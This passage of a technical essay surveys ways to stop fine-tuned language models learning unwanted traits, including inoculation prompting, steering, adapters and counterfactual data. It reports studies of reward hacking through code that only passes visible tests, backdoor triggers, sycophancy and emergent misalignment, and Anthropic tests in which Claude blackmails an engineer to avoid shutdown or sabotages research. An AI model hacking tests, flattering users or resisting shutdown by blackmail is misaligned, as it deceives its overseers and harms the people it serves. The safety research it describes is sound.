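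Suppose every training answer is in French and gives bad advice, with each trait scored from 0 to 1. The model starts at 0 on both traits, and the training answers score 1 on both. In ordinary training, the weights learn both. If an addition during training supplies all of the bad advice and none of the French, the weights learn only the French. Once the developer removes the addition, the model scores 1 on French and 0 on bad advice. If the addition supplies only 0.6 of the bad advice, the weights learn the remaining 0.4. If it also makes the model speak French, the weights learn less French.

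The idea suits traits that are separate parts of an answer, as here, better than it suits a bird classifier. If the type of bird always matches the background, an addition that classifies by background already fits every label, which leaves no training signal for the network to learn about the bird.

### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Two teams introduced *inoculation prompting* in October 2025, in papers whose titles both begin with that name. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Qwen-2-7B on Python solutions that just returned the value a visible test checked for, a form of *reward hacking* (scoring well without doing the task). They left these solutions unchanged but added an instruction to each training prompt. One version began "Your code should only work on the provided test case" and also called for code that fails on all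 other inputs. They removed the instruction at test time.

The resulting model hacked less and solved more problems than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four prompts tested, it did better than before fine-tuning, even though every training example was a hack. It had probably still learned to follow instructions and write proper Python. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use the language C#, worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and testing wasn't enough.

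In another test, they trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using only data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" recovered, with the best wording, most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Naming the wrong feature (food or shoe size) worked much worse. The instruction narrows down the score but doesn't determine it, which may be why the model still learned from the rest of the review.

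In the other October paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began with harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later almost never used Spanish on general questions but still often wrote in capitals. When the prompt instead included an instruction about capitals, the model rarely wrote in capitals but still often used Spanish. The Spanish instruction also reduced the use of capitals somewhat.

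Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still showed the narrow behaviour in the data. For insecure code, a prompt about code with subtle errors also worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not.

The description of the unwanted trait can leave out some details. Tan and colleagues planted a *backdoor* in one dataset, so that the code was insecure only when the request contained a particular string. A prompt that described the model as evil when it saw "an unusual token" largely prevented the backdoor from causing misalignment, even though it didn't identify the string. Calling the model evil without mentioning a token worked much less well. To use this defence, a developer therefore has to suspect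 that a trigger exists but doesn't have to know what it is.

In other cases, small differences in the prompt's wording matter. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on maths conversations in which the user's answer was always right, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced the model's praise but not its agreement. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a rebuilt version of this task, inoculation rarely led the model to correct the user's mistake. A model can therefore agree less often without having learned the intended rule, which is to check the answer.

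### Why stronger prompts usually work better

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple formula for the effect. Let *b* be the untrained model's level of a trait without the prompt, *p* its level with the prompt, and *d* the level in the training examples. After training with the prompt, the level without it is approximately

b + k(d − p)

where k is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose b is 20, d is 80 and k is 1:

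| Level with the prompt, before training | Change during training | Level without the prompt, after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (no effect) | +60 | 80 |
| 60 | +20 | 40 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 90 | −10 | 10 |

The more strongly a training prompt elicits a trait, the less the model learns it, so the prompt should elicit the unwanted trait strongly and the wanted trait as little as possible. Wichers and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned almost none of the brevity but most of the playfulness. But when the responses were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, because its playful responses already tended to be empathetic.

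This suggests that one can choose a prompt with little compute by trying several on the untrained model and picking the one that elicits the most bad behaviour. Across four model-and-task combinations, the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour and how well it worked in training ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The method failed for Qwen-2-7B because none of the prompts elicited any hacking before training, though they reduced it afterwards. Elicitation in the untrained model is therefore a useful guide, but it can't fully explain why a prompt works.

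An experiment by Tan and colleagues gives better evidence that the prompt's meaning matters. They first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish with the prompt "You are Bob." This suppressed Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish directly. A matching prompt about "Alice", whom the model had learned to associate with capitals, worked less well.

Some of the apparent suppression occurs because training with any fixed prompt can tie what the model learns to that prompt, as *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) shows. This makes k less than 1 in the formula. If k were 0.5, even a prompt that has no effect on the model would halve the gain in both traits. Varying the prompt's wording across examples restored the wanted trait but also brought back more of the unwanted one. Placebo prompts help separate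 this effect from that of inoculation itself. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, and prompts that elicited the trait did better than placebos.

If the trait depends on the prompt, a similar prompt can bring it back. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could still trigger misalignment in models inoculated against it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the English instruction with a new token, which is trained while the model's weights are frozen and is unavailable to users after deployment. This outperformed other inoculation methods but failed on sycophancy and harassment. Their analysis indicates that the behaviour remains in the model, but ordinary inputs can't trigger it.

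Another remedy combines the inoculation prompt with clean data. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) consider training sets in which 5% of examples show only the wanted trait and the rest show both. They pair the clean examples with varied ordinary prompts, repeat them until they make up 25% of training, and inoculate the rest. Averaged over six setups, this suppressed the unwanted trait better than plain inoculation and kept more of the wanted one. Part of the gain came from the ordinary prompts, because repeating the same clean examples with the inoculation prompt helped less. Mistaking examples with the unwanted trait for clean ones let much more of that trait through, but inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm.

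### Use in reinforcement learning

Both October papers used fixed training answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward, so the model can discover hacks. Anthropic has tried inoculation in its production reinforcement learning. According to Riché and colleagues, it reduced the misalignment that followed from reward hacking by 75–90%. The models could still learn to hack, but the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, which kept much of it from generalising to worse behaviour. This is a more limited aim than preventing hacking, and Riché and colleagues note that the prompt can also push a model to explore bad strategies more often.

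*Alex Mallen's Shortform* observes that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed prompts that closely described the hack. One plausible reason is that a model generating its own answers acts on its own reading of the prompt, so its behaviour automatically matches the prompt. When the answers come from elsewhere, the developer has to write a prompt that describes what they already contain.

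### Supplying the trait as an activation vector

*Preventative steering* replaces the prompt with a direction inside the network. The developer runs the model with a prompt that elicits the trait and with one that elicits its opposite, and subtracts the average activations:

v = (average with the "evil" prompt) − (average with the "helpful" prompt)

During fine-tuning, preventative steering adds αv to every activation h at a chosen layer, where v is the direction for the unwanted trait and α sets the strength. The developer stops adding v after training. Unlike concept ablation, preventative steering supplies the direction, so the model doesn't have to learn it.

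Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. Steering with an "evil" vector during training reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 96.6% on average. An "evil" prompt reduced them by only about 42%, though it worked better in a larger model. But steering also weakened the narrow behaviour being trained in three of the four datasets. With the legal dataset, harmful answers to legal questions fell from 22.7% to 3.9%.

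Steering did badly in a small reinforcement learning test on ordinary maths problems. Without it, training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the steering vector at the strength used in the other tests, accuracy fell to 38%, while an inoculation prompt left the improvement intact. The difference is probably because the model has to find correct answers while the vector is distorting its activations.

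Steering can also have side effects on other behaviour. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination. Even the strongest steering only partly suppressed hallucination, which stayed at 70% or more in every model. Yet it greatly changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rate fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. This may be partly because steering counteracted the effect of the hallucination data, which had itself weakened refusals. Steering against sycophancy raised the same rate in Llama-3.1-8B from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

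### Supplying the trait as a removable adapter

Some traits are hard to elicit with a prompt, either because the model refuses or because it lacks the ability. Riché and colleagues therefore train the trait into an add-on. They use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves a layer's large weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A. Their *inoculation adapter* works in three steps:

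1. Train one LoRA on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, attach a second LoRA, and train the second on the real data, which show both traits.
3. Discard the first LoRA and deploy the model with the second.

During the second step, a layer's weights are W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, and only B₂ and A₂ can change. The deployed model has W + B₂A₂.

In one setup, the real data were dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment. For the first LoRA, Riché and colleagues took 5,000 general conversations and had another model rewrite the answers to be egregiously misaligned. Using this LoRA during training suppressed misalignment more than inoculation prompting did and preserved a similar amount of French.

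Two variants add *gates*, small trained functions that turn the inoculation adapter (the first LoRA) down for some inputs. The gated adapter multiplies the first LoRA's contribution by a gate value g between 0 and 1. The complementary version also multiplies the second LoRA's contribution by 1 − g.

This method combines naming the trait with adding data. The developer identifies the trait by demonstrating it, which requires thousands of bad examples but no description that the model can follow. Unlike examples of ducks in woods, these examples don't separate the trait from the wanted behaviour that accompanies it in the real data. They also don't have to resemble the real data. On average, adapters trained on the same questions as the real data suppressed the trait no better than adapters trained on a different collection.

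Two controls show that the content of the examples matters. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave about the same result as ordinary training. An adapter trained on an irrelevant trait, such as writing in capitals, helped in several setups but suppressed the unwanted trait significantly less than an adapter trained on that trait. It also reduced the wanted trait, probably because some of what the model learned depended on the adapter being present, as can happen with a fixed prompt.

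### The comparison over nine setups

Riché and colleagues compared these methods with concept ablation and a general penalty in nine setups, using models from five families. The unwanted traits included sycophancy, hate speech and three sources of emergent misalignment. The wanted traits included citing academic sources and using technical terms. Another language model scored most of the answers.

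To combine such different traits, they rescaled each score so that 0 is the untrained model. For the wanted trait, 1 is a model trained on clean data, and for the unwanted trait, 1 is a model trained in the ordinary way on the flawed data. Suppose the score for citing sources is 0.1 in the untrained model and 0.9 after clean training, and a method reaches 0.7. Its rescaled score is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. If its rescaled score for the unwanted trait is 0.2, the trade-off score is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. They used the trade-off score to choose the best version of some methods in each setup. For the main comparison, they averaged the two rescaled scores separately.

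| Method | Wanted trait kept | Unwanted trait suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inoculation adapter | Less than with prompting or steering | Most strongly |
| Gated adapter | About as much as with steering | More than with steering |
| Complementary gated adapter | About as much as in ordinary training | About as much as with steering |
| Prompting and preventative steering | More than with the plain adapter | Less than with the best adapter that keeps as much of the wanted trait |

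The general penalty came last on average, behind even concept ablation. This ordering is tentative because results varied greatly between setups and the confidence intervals were wide. In the four emergent-misalignment setups, the comparison also gave prompting and steering an advantage over the plain adapter, because it used the best of three versions of each but only one attempt at the plain adapter.

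The advantage is clearest where prompts can't elicit the trait. In one setup, every training answer was French text encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model couldn't produce on request. The developer wanted the model to learn the French but not the cipher. With any of the three adapters, the model learned to answer in some French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training answers contained no unencoded French. An inoculation prompt failed to prevent the cipher. Across this and two other setups with hard-to-elicit traits, all three adapters performed well, steering worked in two of the three setups, and prompting was among the weakest methods.

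### Would restraint without a name be enough?

A simpler approach is to limit how much fine-tuning changes the model in general, without identifying any trait. *KL regularization* adds a penalty for changes in the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs:

loss = task loss + λ × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ. Riché and colleagues computed it on neutral conversations, so that the model could change on the task but not elsewhere. This penalty came last, even though they chose the best of three values of λ in each setup. The reason is fairly clear. The formula doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, so it penalizes a model that starts answering neutral questions in French in the same way as one that starts giving malicious answers.

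Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the fine-tuning data instead. This reduced emergent misalignment by about 90%, but also roughly halved the narrow harmful behaviour on average. On arithmetic problems where symbols such as plus and minus had swapped meanings, the penalty stopped the model from learning, with accuracy of 0–1% compared with 30–38% in ordinary training. It didn't hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, so the effect on learning depends on how far the new behaviour is from the old.

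Other general restraints have a similar problem. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured the same trait in others. The two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ a + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

where Φ⁻¹ is a function that stretches percentages near 0 and 100. To illustrate with made-up values, if a is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a 90% rate in the training domain goes with 61% elsewhere, and a 50% rate goes with 31%. When fine-tuning updated all layers, changing the learning rate, the training length or the penalty on large weights mostly moved models along the same line. Models showed less of the trait elsewhere mainly because they had learned less of it in training.

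Mukherjee and colleagues did find that one restraint, updating only the last three layers, made unsafe behaviour spread less for the same amount learned in the training domain. For spread from medical advice to home-repair advice, β was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers. Sycophancy spread equally in both cases. They measured how far one trait spreads, and didn't test KL regularization or whether a model can generalise a wanted trait while leaving out an unwanted one. Still, the results make it unlikely that strengthening an ordinary training penalty could replace knowing which trait to suppress.

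### Letting the user name the feature at test time

Inoculation names the unwanted trait only during training, whereas *focus instruction tuning* teaches a model to respond to features that users name later. In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) pair each training example with an instruction to focus on one feature, ignore another, or both, and the target answer depends on that instruction. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the developer has linked travel writing to the answer "contradiction". For a travel example where the sentence does follow, the target is "follows" if the instruction is to ignore genre, and "contradiction" if it is to focus on genre.

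Like inoculation, this method trains the model to use the spurious feature when asked, but it also shows the model what to do when told to ignore the feature. It therefore needs a label for the spurious feature in each example. In the main artificial tests, Lamb and colleagues also balanced the data so that genre didn't predict the correct answer.

The trained models followed the instructions well even when the correlation was stronger or reversed at test time. On genres absent from training, accuracy stayed above 80% when the models were told to use the meaning or ignore the genre. In a test of social stereotypes, Lamb and colleagues trained models on six kinds of bias and tested them on three others, which the models ignored about as well as the original six. The user still has to know which feature to name, but can choose differently for each question, so the same model can ignore gender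 in one answer and use it in another.

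## Adding data that separate the spurious feature from the answer

Developers can also leave the training procedure alone and add examples until the spurious feature no longer predicts the answer. Three kinds of example can do this:

| Kind of example | Illustration | What someone has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An edit that changes the answer and little else | Rewriting a negative review of a horror film to make it positive | What makes a review positive |
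| An edit that keeps the answer and changes the spurious feature | Moving a duck from a lake to a forest | That the background is spurious |
| A new natural example | Photographing a duck in a wood | Where to look for varied examples |

An example and an edited copy that differ in one chosen respect form a *counterfactual pair*.

### Editing a text until its answer changes

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to rewrite about 2,500 film reviews. Each new version had to fit the opposite label, stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. A rewrite took about five minutes and cost $0.65. Training sets that combine originals with such edits are called *counterfactually augmented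 data*.

Suppose the word "horror" appears in 100 reviews, of which 70 are negative and 30 positive. A horror film can be good, so the workers have no reason to delete the word. Their edited copies therefore add 70 positive and 30 negative reviews that contain it. In the combined data, the word appears in 100 reviews of each kind, so it no longer predicts whether a review is positive or negative. The same happens to any other feature the workers leave alone, even one nobody has noticed. Simple models trained on the original reviews relied on words like "horror" and "romantic", and combining the two sets broke these associations.

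Kaushik and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, using a linear model that weighs individual words and BERT, a pretrained language model:

| Training data | Linear model, original reviews | Linear model, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,400 original reviews | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

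Scores on edited reviews overstate the benefit of the second training set, because workers wrote the training and test edits under the same instructions. Reviews and posts from other sources are a fairer test. On these, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% for Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% for Twitter and from 85.3% to 89.4% for Yelp. So with a few thousand examples, adding edits improved sentiment classification more than adding the same number of originals.

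The second task was natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. A known shortcut in the SNLI dataset is to ignore the premise and guess from the hypothesis. Workers edited the premise, and separately the hypothesis, of about 1,700 SNLI pairs to fit each of the other two answers. The originals and the four edits of each made about 8,300 examples. Many hypotheses now appeared with all three answers, so the shortcut became less reliable. A model that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on ordinary test pairs after training on 8,300 ordinary examples, but 44.0% after training on the edited set. Always choosing the most common answer would score 34.7%.

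### Comparing edits with the same number of ordinary examples

Making a shortcut less useful in training doesn't guarantee that the model will do better elsewhere. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested this for natural language inference. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on three kinds of training set:

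- the 8,300 examples from Kaushik and colleagues, edits included
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, sampled five times
- the 1,700 original examples that the workers had edited

They trained 20 models in each round, with varied settings, and tested them on MultiNLI (MNLI), whose text comes from ten other sources. The median model trained on the edited set did no better than the median model trained on an ordinary set of the same size. It did do better than the one trained on only the 1,700 originals, so the edits were useful as extra data, but new ordinary examples would have been just as useful. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that workers take about as long to edit an example as to write one. If so, there's no obvious reason to pay for edits instead of new examples.

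A likely explanation is that an edit repeats most of its original. The ordinary set contained about 60,200 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 42,500 in the edited set and 21,500 in the originals alone.

The edits also did some harm. One test appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which adds a negation without changing the answer. Models trained with the edits did worse on this test than models trained on ordinary data, and even worse than models trained on only the 1,700 originals.

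In one comparison, training on a set that included edits worked better than training on far more ordinary data. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on the 8,300 examples that included edits, it got 64.6% of the pairs with edited premises right, compared with only 54.3% after training on 500,000 ordinary SNLI examples. But the model trained with edits again had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of edit.

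### When edits change only some of the core features

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He trace the mixed results to the problem mentioned earlier, that core features look spurious if the edits leave them alone. This is easiest to see in a model like the earlier three-feature one, but with two core features, c₁ and c₂, and one spurious feature, s. All three equal the answer in the original examples. The developer then adds one edited example in which the answer changes from +1 to −1:

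| What changes along with the answer | Minimum-norm weights on c₁, c₂, s |
| --- | --- |
| No edited example | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| c₁ and c₂ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| c₁ only | 1, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the edited example requires −w₁ + w₂ + wₛ = −1, while the originals require w₁ + w₂ + wₛ = 1. Together these give w₁ = 1 and w₂ + wₛ = 0. The model has dropped the spurious feature, but also c₂.

Joshi and He analyze a least-squares model with noisy features. If the edits move all the core features to the average of the opposite class, the model puts no weight on the spurious features, even though nobody identified them. If the edits move only some core features, the model also puts no weight on the core features left unedited. Because each feature is noisy, ignoring some core features reduces accuracy. When the edited features carry a small enough part of the signal, this loss outweighs the gain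 from ignoring the spurious features, and the model does worse than one trained without edits.

They looked for the same effect in real data by sorting the SNLI edits by type. For example, changing "eating" to "drinking" replaces a word, and changing "the man" to "the tall man" inserts one. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and each edited set consisted of 700 originals with one type of edit:

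| Training data | Accuracy on insertions | Accuracy on word replacements | Accuracy on negations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SNLI | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Word replacements | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Training on one type of edit helped on test examples of the same type and hurt on the others. The exception was edits that replaced whole phrases, a broad category that overlaps with several others. Models trained on those did better than the baseline on both insertions and word replacements.

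Variety therefore matters more than quantity. With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as the training set included more types of edit. But when Joshi and He added more of the existing edits, these beat ordinary data only up to about 2,000 examples, after which ordinary data did better. Mixing also limited the loss of accuracy on other types of edit. When one type made up just 10% of 7,000 examples, the models were usually about as accurate as the baseline on the others.

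The effect of edits also depends on the model. On MNLI, edits made little difference to BERT (60.2% against 59.7%) but lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text, and it may already have been able to use core features that the edits did not cover.

The workers' habits explain the poor results on negation. They often made a hypothesis contradict its premise by inserting a word like "not", which strengthened SNLI's existing correlation between negation and contradiction. On ordinary MNLI examples that contain a negation but no contradiction, the edits lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%.

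This may also be why edits worked better for film reviews. A review usually expresses its opinion in several places, and a worker has to change most of them before the opposite label fits. In natural language inference, changing one word is often enough, which leaves the other core features unchanged.

Training on the two halves of a pair as unrelated examples also discards the information in how they differ. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, add a training objective that uses the pairing, so the difference between the two inputs helps show the model which features matter. This is close to marking the relevant part of an input.

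### Randomising only the spurious part

Edits that keep the answer can instead change too much. In Gao and colleagues' wildlife photographs, the number of trees behind an elephant is spurious, but the habitat is useful because elephants live in the dry Kenyan savanna and not in Guatemalan forest. The habitat can be essential when the animal is blurred or half hidden. Gao and colleagues therefore pasted each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed its species. They call this kind of edit a *targeted augmentation*.

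The errors below show how much the choice can matter in Gao and colleagues' linear model. They are calculated from their bounds, using the same 5 useful and 500 spurious location features as before, and 250 cameras with unlimited photographs from each. The variance between locations is ten times the variance among photographs from one location. Each error is given as a share of E, the extra error of a model that ignores location.

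| What the developer randomises | Expected extra error |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | At least 50% |
| The 500 spurious features | At most 4% |
| All 505 location features | 100% |

Randomising everything is the worst option here, and it doesn't improve with more cameras, because the model never learns to use the habitat.

The differences were smaller with real photographs. Training used 243 cameras, and the score was macro F1, which averages F1 over species. On new cameras, the model scored 30.2 without augmentation and 34.7 when animals could be placed on any background. Restricting the backgrounds to cameras that had photographed the species raised this to 36.5, compared with 33.3 for the best existing method. Birdsong recordings showed the same pattern, with the score rising from 27.8 to 33.7 with backgrounds from any region and to 37.8 with backgrounds from the same region. On the wildlife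 task, CLIP, a much larger pretrained model, started from 43.5 and gained only 2 points.

These gains depend on naming the unwanted feature. Someone had to identify the background as partly spurious, think of a rule that would roughly preserve the habitat, and obtain masks that separated the animals from their surroundings. A gradient penalty with a mask over the whole background would have discouraged the model from using the habitat along with the spurious parts. Targeted augmentation gives the developer finer control but requires more knowledge of the task.

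### Edits written by language models

Language models can now write the edits, which makes them cheaper and may make them more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) argues that requiring minimal edits leads to simplistic changes. Its method lets a language model rewrite more of the text while changing its sentiment. Adding the rewritten texts to the training data improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than adding edits by people.

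More recent work applies generated edits to *reward models*, which score a language model's replies. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce replies that score highly. A reward model learns from pairs of replies, each marked with the one people preferred. If people often prefer the longer reply because it contains more information, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself, and the language model may then learn to pad its answers.

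Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. To measure a reward model's reliance on jargon, for example, they had a language model rewrite a reply with more jargon, then rewrite the result to remove the jargon. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than one rewrite with the original, helps cancel out other effects of rewriting. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges on 39.4% of the pairs.

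Bharadwaj and colleagues then created new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither reply had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the reply that people had rejected. After further training on these pairs, average disagreement fell to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The average hides large differences:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
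| --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The reason for the two increases is fairly clear. The reply with the unwanted feature loses in every new pair, which teaches the reward model to mark the feature down rather than ignore it. That helps if the model scores the feature too highly. But these reward models already chose lists about as often as people did, and chose flattering replies less often than people did, so the new pairs overcorrected. A developer using this method needs to know how strongly the model relies on a feature as well as which feature to name.

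*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that trains a reward model without a list of spurious features. A language model lists the qualities a good answer should have, such as accuracy and relevance, and then makes answers better or worse in one quality at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also takes pairs of answers, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels each pair a tie. Neither answer is any good for the new question, so length and formatting shouldn't make one better than the other.

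If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ turns a score difference into a probability. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. If the reward model scores the longer answer 2 points higher, it rises to 1.13.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. Most of the gain came from questions about safety and reasoning, and ordinary chat didn't improve. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text, even though it hadn't trained on those changes.

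Every version of Crome with ties did better than the version that only improved and degraded single qualities. Srivastava and colleagues also tried making ties by paraphrasing an answer, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content that determines the answer's quality. Reusing existing answers with a new question avoids this. Crome still relies on a list, but a list of core features. Based on Joshi and He's argument, the reward model might neglect a quality missing from that list, although the original preference pairs remain in the training data and should limit this.

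### Teaching Claude which principle the examples follow

When the unwanted rule is a general disposition, it's harder to say which examples would separate it from the intended one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in three fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, Claude can blackmail an engineer to stop him from shutting it down. In another, it can sabotage research, and in the third, it can frame someone for a crime.

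The obvious approach was to train on similar cases. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios with the same structure and kept the responses in which the model didn't take the unethical option. They also tried adding a prompt about honesty, transparency and respect for rules while generating the responses, and removing it before training. With that prompt, the model was more likely to explain the ethical reasons for its choice. A third dataset reversed the roles, so that a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over the three scenarios:

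| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on test-like cases didn't reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same problem. It was trained on test-like cases and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very different from the test, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such cases.

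Thousands of refusals in similar scenarios fit the rule "act ethically", but they also fit "don't choose the unethical option in scenarios like these". Adding more scenarios of the same kind can't separate the two rules, and it makes the test less informative because a model that learned either rule would pass. Advice about other people's dilemmas is evidence for the broader rule because the narrow rule doesn't cover giving advice.

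However, changing the situation wasn't enough by itself. Claude had also rewritten each response in the advice data to follow its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the starting point, so most of the improvement on the test came from what the responses said. A response that explains why blackmail is wrong narrows down the rules the model could learn more than one that just answers the email.

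In one variant, the responses were still ethical but followed an added prompt that told Claude to stop at nothing. This reduced misalignment further, as the formula for inoculation predicts.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well. A large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The documents describe the intended rule directly, rather than using counterexamples to break a correlation.

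In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more directly how such documents can resolve what later examples leave ambiguous. Before any alignment fine-tuning, they trained models on documents discussing a specification of the model's intended behaviour. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed.

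Anthropic has tested its methods mostly on its own small and mid-sized models, and the researchers don't fully understand why the documents work. They don't expect training on them to prevent a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Training in such an environment keeps adding evidence for the unwanted rule, even if the documents describe the intended one.

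## How people and models find the features to name

Someone has to notice a spurious feature before a developer can name it. The one in Waterbirds is already known because Sagawa and colleagues put it there. Shortcuts in real data are less obvious. In the sugar beet study, the researchers saw that the network was using the agar only after its implausibly high accuracy led them to look at heat maps.

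### Looking at explanations

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They added a signal to one class of training images: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the signal.

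They asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Some knew about the possible spurious signals and others didn't. These are the median ratings for spurious models:

| What participants saw | Not told about the signals | Told about the signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
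| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but participants who hadn't heard about the signals never clearly rejected a spurious model. Some of this caution extended to normal models, whose rating fell from 4 to 3 when people saw influential training images. Among participants who knew about the signals, only concept scores led people to reject a spurious model. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, so users must already suspect a signal to test for it.

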